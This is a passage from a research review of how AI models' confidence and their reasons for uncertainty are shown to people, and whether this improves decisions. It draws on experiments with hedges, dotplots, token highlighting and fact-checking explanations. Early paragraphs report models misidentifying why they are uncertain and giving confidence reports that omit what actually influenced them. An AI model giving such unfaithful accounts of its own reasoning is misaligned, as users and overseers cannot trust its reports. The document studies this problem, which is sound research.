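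Training a model to be more faithful may not solve the problem. Sun's thesis describes training three models to do better on particular tests of reasoning traces, then checking them on other tests. Some tests changed the input or the trace, while others removed knowledge from the model. The gains often failed to carry over, particularly among tests that change the text. A trace that passes one of these tests may fail another, and none of them tested reasons for confidence.

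### Reasons for the uncertainty itself

A few studies come closer to testing what models say about their own uncertainty. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* finds that models often misidentify the source of their uncertainty. They tend to attribute it to an ambiguous question and seldom to their own inability to answer. A user who believes that wrong explanation will reword the question and get another poor answer.

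Nan and colleagues tested causes by clarifying the questions and measuring how much the spread of answers shrank. Their results support a label that a second model picked after reading ten answers, but they don't show that a model can explain its own uncertainty while it is answering.

A model's stated confidence can also be caused by something outside the documents it is given, such as the framing of its instructions. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested models with documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. For one Claude model, stated confidence predicted whether it would follow a document, but the direction depended on the instructions. Normally, the model was less likely to follow the document when it was more confident. When instructed to ignore the document and use its own knowledge, it often followed the document anyway, with high confidence.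 The paper concludes that this model's confidence reflected the framing of the instructions rather than the model's knowledge. If the model had explained its confidence by citing the document's contents, the explanation would probably have left out the effect of the instructions.

Confidence can respond to something the model fails to report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered the internal activations of eight models on some trials and only pretended to on others. Each model then reported whether anything had changed and how confident it was in that report. In two of the eight, confidence carried some information about whether an alteration had taken place. In the clearer case, the yes-or-no report carried none, but confidence averaged 0.62 after a real alteration and 0.86 after a fake one. In a randomly chosen pair of one real and one fake trial, confidence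 was lower on the real one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So something lowered this model's confidence, and its report didn't identify it. The effect was weak, and altering activations is very different from giving a model two conflicting documents, but the same kind of failure would make a stated reason wrong.

A direct test for fact-checking would start with claims whose paired documents disagree. An experimenter would measure the model's entropy after removing the disagreement and, as a control, after a similar edit that leaves it in place. This would separate the claims where the disagreement raised the entropy from those where it made no difference. The experimenter would also give the model the original documents and ask why it was unsure. If its explanations cite the disagreement for 80 of 100 claims in the first group and 78 of 100 in the second, they mostly report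 that the documents disagree, whether or not the disagreement affected the model's confidence.

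## What do people understand from numbers, words and pictures of confidence?

Many systems show only an overall confidence level, or mark the parts of an answer where confidence is lower, without giving a reason. Such a display can't give the wrong reason, but people may still misread it, or read it correctly and make no better decisions than they would without it.

### Four kinds of display

Google's People + AI Guidebook gives advice to designers of AI products. Its chapter on trust, Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, describes four ways to display confidence. Each leaves something out:

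| Display | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "High", "medium" or "low" | Differences within a category |
| Alternative answers | "Poison oak, maple or blackberry" | How far ahead the first answer is |
| Number | "Poison oak (80%)" | The other candidates, and whether 80% is high for this task |
| Graphic | A forecast with a shaded range | Often, which values within the range are more likely |

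A design team that shows confidence as categories has to choose the cutoffs. If "high" starts at 0.70, confidences of 0.69 and 0.71 get different labels, while 0.71 and 0.99 get the same one. Google PAIR recommends telling people what to do at each level, so "low" might come with "take another photo".

A list of alternatives is especially useful when the model's confidence is low, because it prompts people to use their own judgment. But the list can look the same when confidence is high. For example, a fact-checking model might give its three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for one claim and 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10 for another, but list the same labels in the same order for both.

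Google PAIR considers numbers risky because people need to understand probability to interpret them. A new user of a plant app may not know whether 80% is good, and someone who has played a song many times may wonder why it is only a 97% match. Precise figures such as 85.8% and 87% can also confuse people when the difference doesn't affect what they should do. PAIR advises leaving confidence out when it wouldn't affect a decision or would mislead people. This advice draws partly on Google's unpublished user research, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is.

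A number can also describe the whole system rather than the individual case. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) describes a small decision tree that predicts heart disease and is right for 92% of test patients. The tree bases its "low risk" prediction on 1,519 records for one group of patients and on 19 for another. A display that showed only the 92% would look the same for patients in both groups, though the second prediction has much less evidence behind it.

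### Caution can make decisions worse

Researchers have measured at least four effects of confidence displays. Comprehension is whether people can say what the display means. Trust is how confident they say they are in the system. Reliance is what they do with an answer, such as accepting it or checking it elsewhere. Accuracy is how often their final answers are right.

The word "trust" sometimes covers both attitude and action, as it does in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines appropriate trust as following a system's correct recommendations and not its incorrect ones. Overtrust is following an incorrect recommendation, which this report calls overreliance, and undertrust is rejecting a correct one.

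Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. A person who rejects its answer picks the other one, so they are right when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. These figures are invented:

| | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Person's correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 48 | 32 | 56 |
| Display that makes people warier of every answer | 36 | 24 | 52 |
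| Display that makes people warier of wrong answers | 48 | 12 | 76 |

With either display, people accept 60 answers instead of 80, and overreliance falls. But the first display makes people less accurate, because they also reject more right answers. Researchers can't tell the two displays apart if they measure only acceptance. They also can't do so by asking people how much they trust a recommendation or how satisfied they are with its explanation. Google PAIR includes both questions among its examples for testing a confidence display.

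### Percentages and counts

"90% confident" and "right in 180 of 200 similar cases" give the same rate, but the second also shows how much evidence the rate is based on. If a system was right in 18 of 20 cases, a standard 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 70% to 97%. For 180 of 200, it runs from about 85% to 93%.

*Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) compared two ways of stating confidence, percentages and counts, in a study of 86 people. They imagined living in a retirement village where an AI predicted their risk of heart disease. They read a prediction with a short explanation and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept the prediction. They then saw the AI's confidence and rated the prediction again. One group saw only percentages, another saw counts with the percentage in brackets, and a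 third saw one format and then the other. The researchers chose the confidence levels, 90% and 65%, rather than calculating them from the model.

The confidence level affected acceptance more than the format did. In the two groups that saw one format, a confidence of 90% raised acceptance by 0.50 points on average, and 65% lowered it by 0.25. In the third group, 90% raised it by 0.53 and 65% lowered it by 0.51. The difference between the formats was not statistically significant in either comparison. How good people said they were with numbers made no significant difference either.

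Zukerman and Maruf suggest that stating a confidence may make people more willing to accept a prediction only when the confidence is high, since 65% lowered acceptance despite being well above chance. But this reaction may be reasonable, because the first message stated the prediction without qualification. Someone who took that to mean about 80% confidence should become less willing to accept the prediction on learning that the figure is 65%.

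The group that saw only counts also seemed to consider the amount of evidence. Acceptance rose by 0.43 points when the count was out of 200 and fell by 0.23 when it was out of 20. However, the experiment used only four of the eight possible combinations of prediction, confidence and sample size. The large sample always appeared with either a confident "at risk" or an unconfident "not at risk", and the small sample with the other two. The same result would appear if people ignored the sample size and paid more attention to the percentage when the prediction was "at risk".

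When asked which format would help them make a better decision, people in the third group chose the count 90 times out of 116 and the percentage alone 10 times. But the count always came second and included the percentage, so they may have preferred having more information. The experiment measured people's opinions of the messages and their willingness to accept predictions, but didn't test whether they understood the messages or made more accurate decisions.

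Giving both formats doesn't guarantee understanding. A public tool for predicting the success of fertility treatment tells a patient, for example, that her chance of a first baby after one cycle is 35.04%, and adds that this means about 35 couples in 100. Sivaprasad and Reiter looked at feedback from 37 patients who had used the tool, and 24% of them said they didn't understand what their results meant. The patients' most common question was whether the prediction still applied to them, given facts about themselves that the tool hadn't asked for. A clearer percentage wouldn't answer that question. (This was anonymous feedback, so it shows how many patients felt confused but not what they had misread.)

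People may also see confidence numbers from several systems at once. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams, with two AI systems on each team. The humans gave a first answer, saw each system's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. When the question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine, one system gave the wrong answer, carbon, with 93% confidence, and the other gave the right one, nitrogen, with 87%.

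An observer noted what the teams cited when they revised their answers. They cited agreement between AI systems in 54.8% of these decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0% and confidence scores in only 2.2%. Ignoring the scores seems sensible, because relying on them gave the right answer just 52.3% of the time. A score of 93% from one system and 87% from another can't be compared unless both are calibrated in the same way. The teams got 81.7% of their final answers right, compared with 42.8% of their first answers. But the study didn't vary the scores, so it can't show how the same teams would have done with better scores or none.

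### What "likely" means to different readers

Words avoid false precision, but people attach very different probabilities to the same phrase. In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped lead the group, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

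Specialists can define words such as "likely" and "common", but readers may not know or use the definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%, while a reader might use it for anything above 50%. In medicine, a "common" side effect can be one that 10 in 100 people get, which many patients wouldn't call common.

Adding numbers to words can help. Zukerman and Maruf describe an experiment by Vromans and colleagues that compared risks for people in general with risks for people like the patient. When the risks were given only in words, patients judged the personal ones to be higher and less accurate. This difference disappeared when numbers were added. A label like "likely (about 70%)" also lets people who understand percentages rely on the number instead of their own idea of "likely".

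A language model's answer often has no confidence word, so readers judge it by other features. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's estimates of how likely those answers were to be right. People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the models' internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to it, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study measured what people believed about the answers, not what they would do with them.

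### Hedges help when they are in the right places

A hedge is the obvious way to express uncertainty in a written answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, and most of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

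Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, say that hedging in this experiment lowered acceptance without improving accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report in their summary that accuracy improved. Kim and colleagues' results still agree with the paper's main point that a hedge is useful only if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

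The study tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A human player saw a target pattern and told an AI which pieces to place, but couldn't see the AI's pieces or its board, so a request for "the pink piece" might fit several pieces. The 210 participants read the conversations up to one of the AI's moves. They rated how likely the move was to be right and how confident the AI sounded, then said how they would respond, for example by accepting the move, undoing it or asking about it. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

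| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Message, description, and hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| Message, description, and hedges when the AI was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
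| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A description of the piece helped considerably, even though the AI sounded just as confident, because people could compare the description with the instruction.

For the third row, the researchers looked up which moves were wrong and added hedges only to those. This lowered acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, and people did about as well as those who could see the board. No real product could do this, because it would need a way to identify which of its moves were wrong.

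In the fourth row, which is closer to what a product could do, the hedge appeared whenever the AI's reported probabilities for the possible pieces had an entropy above 1.34 nats. Of the 42 moves this rule picked out, 29 (69%) were wrong. But 64% of all the moves were wrong, so the rule was hardly better than choosing at random. Among these 42 moves, the hedge lowered acceptance of the wrong ones from 57% to 41% and of the right ones from 87% to 49%.

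We can combine the two acceptance rates by counting a decision as good if someone accepts a right move or doesn't accept a wrong one. About 43% of decisions were good with the original message, 56% with the description, 67% with the researchers' hedges, and 54% with the AI's own. Adding the AI's own hedges to the description gave no benefit, though the small drop could be due to chance. People responded to both sets of hedges, and the AI sounded about equally unsure with each, but its own hedges didn't help because they were in the wrong places.

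This experiment measured people's ratings and intended actions. Their choices didn't affect the game, so the experiment doesn't show whether undoing a move or asking about it would have led to the right piece.

### Dots, ranges and moving pictures

When a forecast is about a quantity, such as the arrival time of a bus, a picture can show the whole range of possibilities. A quantile dotplot does this with a small number of dots. To draw one with 20 dots, a program divides the forecast into 20 slices of equal probability and places one dot for each slice. Each dot then stands for a 5% chance. Here is an invented forecast:

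| Minutes until the bus arrives | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | ● | ●● | ●● | ●●● | ●●● | ●●● | ●● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

Someone who will reach the stop in just under 8 minutes can count the dots before 8. There are three, so the chance of missing the bus is 3 in 20, or 15%. To keep the chance at 5%, they would have to arrive before the second dot, which is at 7 minutes.

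Leaving out one dot at each end gives a 90% interval from 7 to 15 minutes. The interval is compact but shows less than the dots. It doesn't show that 10 minutes is more likely than 14, and readers can't use it to work out their chance of missing the bus if they reach the stop in 8 minutes. They may also think the bus can't arrive outside the range.

An animation can show one possible outcome at a time, with the bus arriving after 9 minutes, then 12, then 7. Viewers see the uncertainty as variation and don't need to understand a probability scale. But they have to watch for a while and remember what they saw. This forecast gives a 15% chance that the bus arrives in under 8 minutes. If the program picks outcomes at random, 20 frames would usually include between one and six of these early arrivals, so a short look gives only a rough idea of the chance.

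*When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) tested comprehension by asking people to estimate probabilities from different displays. Their estimates varied less with dotplots than with smooth curves, by a factor of about 1.15. The gain is modest, and better estimates don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people chose when to leave for a bus, with rewards that depended on their choices. With 50-dot plots, their choices were worth 97% of the best possible expected reward, about 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent. Graphs of the cumulative probability worked nearly as well. Both did better than text, whose effect depended on which probability it included.

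These experiments don't establish that dotplots help people judge an AI's confidence. A bus's arrival time has a range of possible values, and people can weigh a longer wait against the risk of missing the bus. A fact-checker's 45% is a single probability, so a 20-dot plot would show 9 dots of one color and 11 of another, with no range of values to display. The bus forecast also described the uncertainty well, whereas a dotplot of an overconfident model's confidence would make the number easier to read but no more accurate.

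There is some evidence that other pictures of AI uncertainty can help people. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites Zhao and colleagues (2023), who found that showing uncertainty in ordered levels helped people use a model more appropriately. It also cites Lee and Tok (2025), who found that showing uncertainty as distances between cases could improve task performance.

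### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

A long answer can be reliable in one place and doubtful in another, so a single score may not show people what to check. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. Their final sample was 192 people in the United States. Most had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four and wrong on four. They could follow links in the AI's answer or search the web before deciding.

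The text came from GPT-4o-mini and was the same for everyone. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty, and three more groups of 48 each saw a different display:

- For the whole answer, a red bar showed the model's uncertainty as a percentage. The model had supplied the number itself when asked.
- For the steps, a diagram linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. These numbers also came from the model, and the researchers then adjusted them with a method from earlier work.
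- For the words, a darker red background marked words that the model had been less certain to write. People could point at a word to see its score, or set a threshold so that only the more uncertain words stayed red.

The word scores came from the model's token probabilities. For a word of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the program averaged their logarithms, converted the average back to a probability of 0.71, and gave the word an uncertainty of 0.29.

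These are the main results. The confidence ratings run from 1 to 5:

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Confidence in own answer | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Marking words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't change agreement significantly, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy, the time they took or their confidence in the AI.

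The word display didn't improve accuracy because people agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these changes almost cancel out. The display neither made people warier overall nor helped them pick out the wrong answers, which are the effects one might expect from showing uncertainty.

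One possible explanation is that people misread the red words. Token probabilities depend partly on wording, so a model that is equally likely to write "often" or "usually" gives neither word a high probability, even if it gives the fact itself a high one. The crucial word in a false statement may be unmarked because the model gave it a high probability. An answer with only a few pale marks could then look as though the AI had checked it. The study didn't measure what people thought the colors meant, so this is a guess. Some participants said the marks helped them decide what to verify, and others called them visual noise.

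The step display reduced outside checking. The paper reports a rate of 31.8% for clicking on links, against 55.7% without an uncertainty display, and 24.7% for searching the web, against 34.2%. (The link figures may be average numbers of clicks, because one of their confidence intervals goes above 100%.) People who saw the steps also said more often that they had relied on the AI's response, 74.3% of the time compared with 67.5%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. This could be a serious problem, because the same model produced both the diagram and the answer.

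The reduced checking didn't measurably lower accuracy, perhaps because checking didn't help much on these questions. One participant who reported careful web searches and high confidence still got only half the answers right. In an easier subject, where a quick search would reveal the mistake, less checking could lower accuracy more.

It is also unclear whether people benefited from being less confident in their own answers. Those who saw no display were correct about two-thirds of the time and rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5, so some extra doubt may have been justified. But doubt is most useful when it is greater for wrong answers than for right ones, and the study found no sign that any display increased that difference.

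The three displays differ in more than their level of detail. One uses the model's percentage for its whole answer, another uses adjusted percentages for its arguments, and the third uses token probabilities. They also look different, and the diagram reorganizes the answer into arguments for and against. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail has its own usual methods and graphics, and that using the same ones throughout would have made some displays unrealistic and put them at a disadvantage. They also reviewed the scores by hand to remove obvious conflicts between the displays.

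This is a good defense if the aim is to compare three displays that a company might build. But the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences. People might agree more with a word-level display because token probabilities make most of the text look certain, and a whole-answer score from the same probabilities might have the same effect. The paper mentions that token probabilities can be shown for each word or combined into one score for a step or a whole answer, so an experiment could use them at all three levels, even if the result were a less realistic product.

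## Do people decide better when told why a model is unsure?

In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people were no more accurate when shown which words or steps a model was unsure about. A reason might help more, because people can learn from it what to check. The experiments below show that reasons can help people predict how confident a model will be, but not yet that they help people decide when to accept its answers.

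### Predicting a model's confidence

Le and colleagues tested whether counterfactual explanations help people understand a model's confidence. They trained one simple model to predict whether a person earns less than $50,000 and another to predict whether an employee will leave a company. For each model, they divided 90 people equally among three groups. The control group saw only the details of each case and the predicted class. The second group also saw tables listing altered versions of the case and the model's confidence in each, while the third saw graphs of how the confidence changes as one feature varies.

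One table described a 63-year-old service worker whom the model expected to earn less than $50,000:

| Occupation | Confidence shown | Probability of "less than $50,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Service (the actual occupation) | 57.8% | 79% |
| Skilled specialty | 42.1% | 71% |
| Manager | 30.1% | 65% |

The last column, which participants didn't see, is calculated from the study's definition of confidence as the margin between the two classes' probabilities. A margin of 30% means probabilities of 65% and 35%. Someone who read "30.1%" as the chance that the prediction was right would have concluded that it was probably wrong.

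The participants then answered ten questions. Each question showed three people and asked which prediction the model would be most confident in. Participants gained 1 point for a right answer, lost 2 for a wrong one, and got zero for choosing "I don't have enough information to decide". For both models, tables and graphs each led to higher scores and higher self-reported trust than no explanation. Scores didn't differ significantly between tables and graphs. In the income study, people trusted graphs more than tables and were more satisfied with them, but these differences weren't significant in the employee study.

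The control group was easy to beat because it never saw a confidence score and had little chance to learn what affected it. Guessing every time would score −10 on average, while always choosing "not enough information" would score zero. The gap between the groups therefore depends partly on how often the control group guessed. A harder comparison would show the control group some ordinary cases with their confidence scores.

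Some questions also required little more than looking up the answer. One asked about three 25-year-olds who differed only in occupation, and their occupations were the three in the table above. Le and colleagues analyzed 1,112 written comments in which people gave reasons for their choices. When the explanation concerned a category such as occupation, 89% to 100% of the correct answers came from matching the question to an example, whereas nearly all the correct answers described a trend when it concerned a quantity such as age.

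The comments also showed some consistent mistakes. In the employee study, most categories appeared as numbers, and many people assumed that a higher number meant higher confidence. Of the wrong answers about categories, this accounted for 39 of 41 with tables and 21 of 27 with graphs. It never happened in the income study, where the categories had names. The usual mistake there was to reverse the direction, by picking the case with the lowest confidence or reading a rising trend as a falling one.

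Other people relied too heavily on the nearest example. One explanation showed that the model was very confident that an employee with a daily rate of 400 would leave. Asked to choose among rates of 200, 201 and 247, one participant picked 247 because it was closest to 400. The right choice was 200, because the model's confidence that someone would leave rose as the rate fell. People saw the trend more easily with graphs, but many wouldn't apply it to values beyond the ends of the graph.

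Some participants also refused to apply an explanation about a sales representative to a lab technician. Le and colleagues treat this as a limit of the tables, because changing the daily rate would move their model's output in the same direction for both jobs. But the participants could not have known this. Their caution would have been justified with a model where the effect of one feature depends on another, as in many newer credit models.

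Unlike many explanations, these were faithful about the changes they showed, because each confidence value in the tables and graphs came from running the model on the altered case. But the participants never had to decide whether a prediction was right, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved or whether it would help anyone make better decisions.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 236 people estimated house prices with help from a model. The explanations were about the predicted price, not the model's confidence. Some people saw a single counterfactual, such as a slightly larger house with a higher predicted price. Others saw a range of values for each feature. Only the ranges significantly improved people's estimates compared with no explanation, but the difference between ranges and single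 counterfactuals wasn't itself significant.

In the next part of the experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for new houses, with no explanation on the screen. None of the groups did significantly better than the others. Le and colleagues' participants could look at an explanation while they answered, so their success doesn't show that they would remember anything useful for the next case.

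### Reasons in a fact-checking task

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment by the CLUE fact-checking team. They recruited 208 people online and showed each of them eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. Participants had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

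One group of 70 also got a reason for the AI's certainty, written with the CLUE method. A second group of 69 got a reason for the verdict instead. The remaining 69 got an explanation that only repeated the verdict and the percentage, so they were still told how certain the AI was.

| | Reason for certainty | Reason for verdict | No reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was correct | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
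| Used the prediction when it was incorrect | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Good decisions | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Usefulness of the explanation (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |
| Helpfulness for judging reliability (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The "good decisions" row isn't in the paper. It counts using a correct prediction or declining an incorrect one, and gives the two equal weight because the AI was right about half the claims. By this measure, the groups are within about a point of each other. (Doing more research on a correct prediction costs time but isn't really a mistake, so this is only a rough measure of accuracy.)

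The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's correct or incorrect predictions, how confident they were in their decisions (p = .652), or how much they trusted the system. People who got a reason for the AI's certainty used 32.1% of its incorrect predictions, compared with 35.5% for people who got no reason. With four incorrect predictions per person and about 70 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about eight points, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

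Both groups that got reasons rated them as more helpful for judging the AI's reliability than the group without reasons rated the repeated verdict. Only the reasons for the verdict scored significantly higher than the repeated verdict on usefulness for each decision. Usefulness ratings averaged 5.30 when the AI was correct and 4.56 when it was incorrect. People were also more likely to say they had used the explanation when the AI was correct, even though reasons for doubt are most useful when it is wrong.

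### Why the reasons made so little difference

People could read the documents themselves. In a pilot version, they had to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues changed the question and added the time limit to make people pay more attention to the AI. When asked what they had based each decision on, participants still named the documents most often, 67.8% of the time, followed by the explanation (51.8%), the AI's verdict (41.1%) and its certainty (31.0%). Only three of the 208 never opened a document.

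The certainty figures also had little chance to help, because the study crossed correct and incorrect predictions with high and low certainty, so high-certainty predictions were no more likely to be right. Participants didn't know this and used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, a preference that didn't improve their accuracy. Giving a reason for a certainty level can't make that level more informative, so a reason could help only if it led people to a flaw in the AI's use of the documents. In ordinary use, a reasonably calibrated system would be right more often when it was more certain, and a reason might then help more.

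The reasons weren't always easy to use. For example, the AI labeled as false the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, and gave its certainty as 31%. That can't be the probability of "false", because the most probable of three labels must have at least 33%. The figure is presumably derived from entropy, which the researchers used to measure uncertainty. A participant could easily have taken the 31% to mean that the claim was probably true.

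The explanation for this 31% cited, among other things, the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" in one document as agreeing with the claim, but they came from a denial that a professor had said this. The reason for the verdict was much clearer: someone had misrepresented a quotation, and a well-placed windmill repays its energy within about three years. Some participants who got reasons for the AI's certainty found them contradictory or hard to follow, while others said the reasons helped them judge when to trust the AI less.

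The strange reason may still be the true one. A model might really become less certain because it sees the words of a false claim repeated in a document that denies it. But this experiment can't show whether the explanations are faithful, because the researchers edited them by hand. They gave the explanations a consistent structure and similar lengths, and added discussion of the chosen phrases or the certainty percentage where it was missing. The experiment therefore tests only whether explanations of this kind are useful.

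Professional fact-checkers might use reasons differently from people recruited online. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, fact-checkers said they wanted explanations that they could verify and replicate, and that covered uncertainty and gaps in the information. They preferred specific explanations that are easy to check, but they emphasized retracing the model's steps so much that the paper advises against cutting details for brevity.

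CLUE meets only part of this request, because it can point to phrases for a fact-checker to look up but isn't suited to reporting gaps in the information. Interviews also record what people want, which may not be what helps them decide. The online participants appreciated explanations that didn't measurably improve their decisions.

### Five medical experts

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* reports a test in which five medical experts each judged nine images of blood cells. They first saw the model's prediction with an uncertainty score and said how far they agreed with the prediction. They then saw which parts of the image contributed most to the uncertainty, and said whether this had raised, lowered or not changed their confidence in the prediction.

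The nine images came in three groups of three:

| Prediction | Uncertainty score | Change in experts' confidence after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Low | Tended to rise |
| Incorrect | High | Tended to fall |
| Incorrect | Low | Mixed |

Before they saw any explanation, the experts agreed with the incorrect predictions in 12 of 30 responses (40%). The paper concludes that uncertainty scores alone aren't enough to prevent overreliance. This is probably true, but half of the incorrect predictions had low uncertainty scores, so for those the score gave the experts no warning. There was also no group without scores, so the experts could have agreed with more than 40% of the incorrect predictions if they hadn't seen them.

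The explanations seemed to help in the first two groups, where the uncertainty score already matched whether the prediction was right. The last group matters most because the score there was misleading, and only the explanation could have warned the experts. In four of the 15 responses, the explanation made an expert more confident in a wrong prediction, and each time the expert said this was because it matched their own sources of uncertainty. The paper presents this as context that makes the mixed result look better, but it could equally be a warning, because the experts agreed with the model about what was difficult in the image and took that as a sign that its answer was right.

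With only five experts, the study can show very little. Even if the 30 responses were independent, a 95% interval for the rate of agreement would run from about 25% to 58%, and responses from the same expert aren't independent. All the experts saw the explanation second and were asked directly whether it had changed their confidence, which may have encouraged them to report a change. They also didn't make a new decision after seeing it. The study offers useful ideas for a larger experiment, but it doesn't establish that explaining uncertainty improves diagnosis.

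### Confidence without accuracy

Many more experiments have tested explanations of an AI's answer than reasons for its confidence, and they show that an explanation can affect people's confidence and accuracy differently. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 students solve visual puzzles. The students gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it, either in words or as a heatmap. They could change their answer after each step.

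| | Before the AI's answer | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy but not their confidence, which rose only with the explanation. The explanation didn't make them more accurate, but a student who noticed only the increase in confidence might think it had helped. The sample is small, though, so the study might have missed an effect of the explanations on accuracy.

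In a second experiment, 100 people solved similar puzzles, and those who had the AI's answer did equally well with or without an explanation. But a third experiment gave 80 people ten logic questions in words, and there the explanations helped a great deal. The AI was right on six of the ten:

| What people saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
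|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the AI's explanations, people were more accurate than the AI on its own, which was right 60% of the time. The explanations raised both acceptance of right answers and correction of wrong ones, so they did more than make people agree. (The paper prints the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's mistakes, so one of the two is probably a copying error.)

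Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem because readers can compare each step with the question, whereas with visual puzzles they have to translate the words back into shapes. The experiments also used different AI models, so they can't isolate the cause. The probabilities differed as well. On the logic questions, the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and in those cases displaying its probabilities could do little to expose the mistake.

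If this account is right, a reason for doubt should work best when readers can check it against something in front of them. "These two trials report opposite results" would be a better reason than "the model has seen few cases like this", even if both were true. But the experiment tested explanations of answers rather than explanations of confidence. A reader who finds a flaw in an argument for an answer learns something about the answer, while a flaw in a reason for 45% confidence might only mean that the figure should have been 60%.

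### Can readers tell a true reason from an invented one?

Readers can check only part of a stated reason. If a fact-checking model reports low confidence "because the two documents disagree", readers can compare the documents and may reject the reason if the documents agree. If the documents do disagree, readers still can't tell from them whether the disagreement lowered the model's confidence.

Participants in Warren and colleagues' study noticed when an explanation didn't match the documents, and became more critical. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly finds that people's reliance on an answer depends on whether the explanation contains inconsistencies. Looking for inconsistencies works well against careless explanations but can't catch a consistent explanation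 that names the wrong cause.

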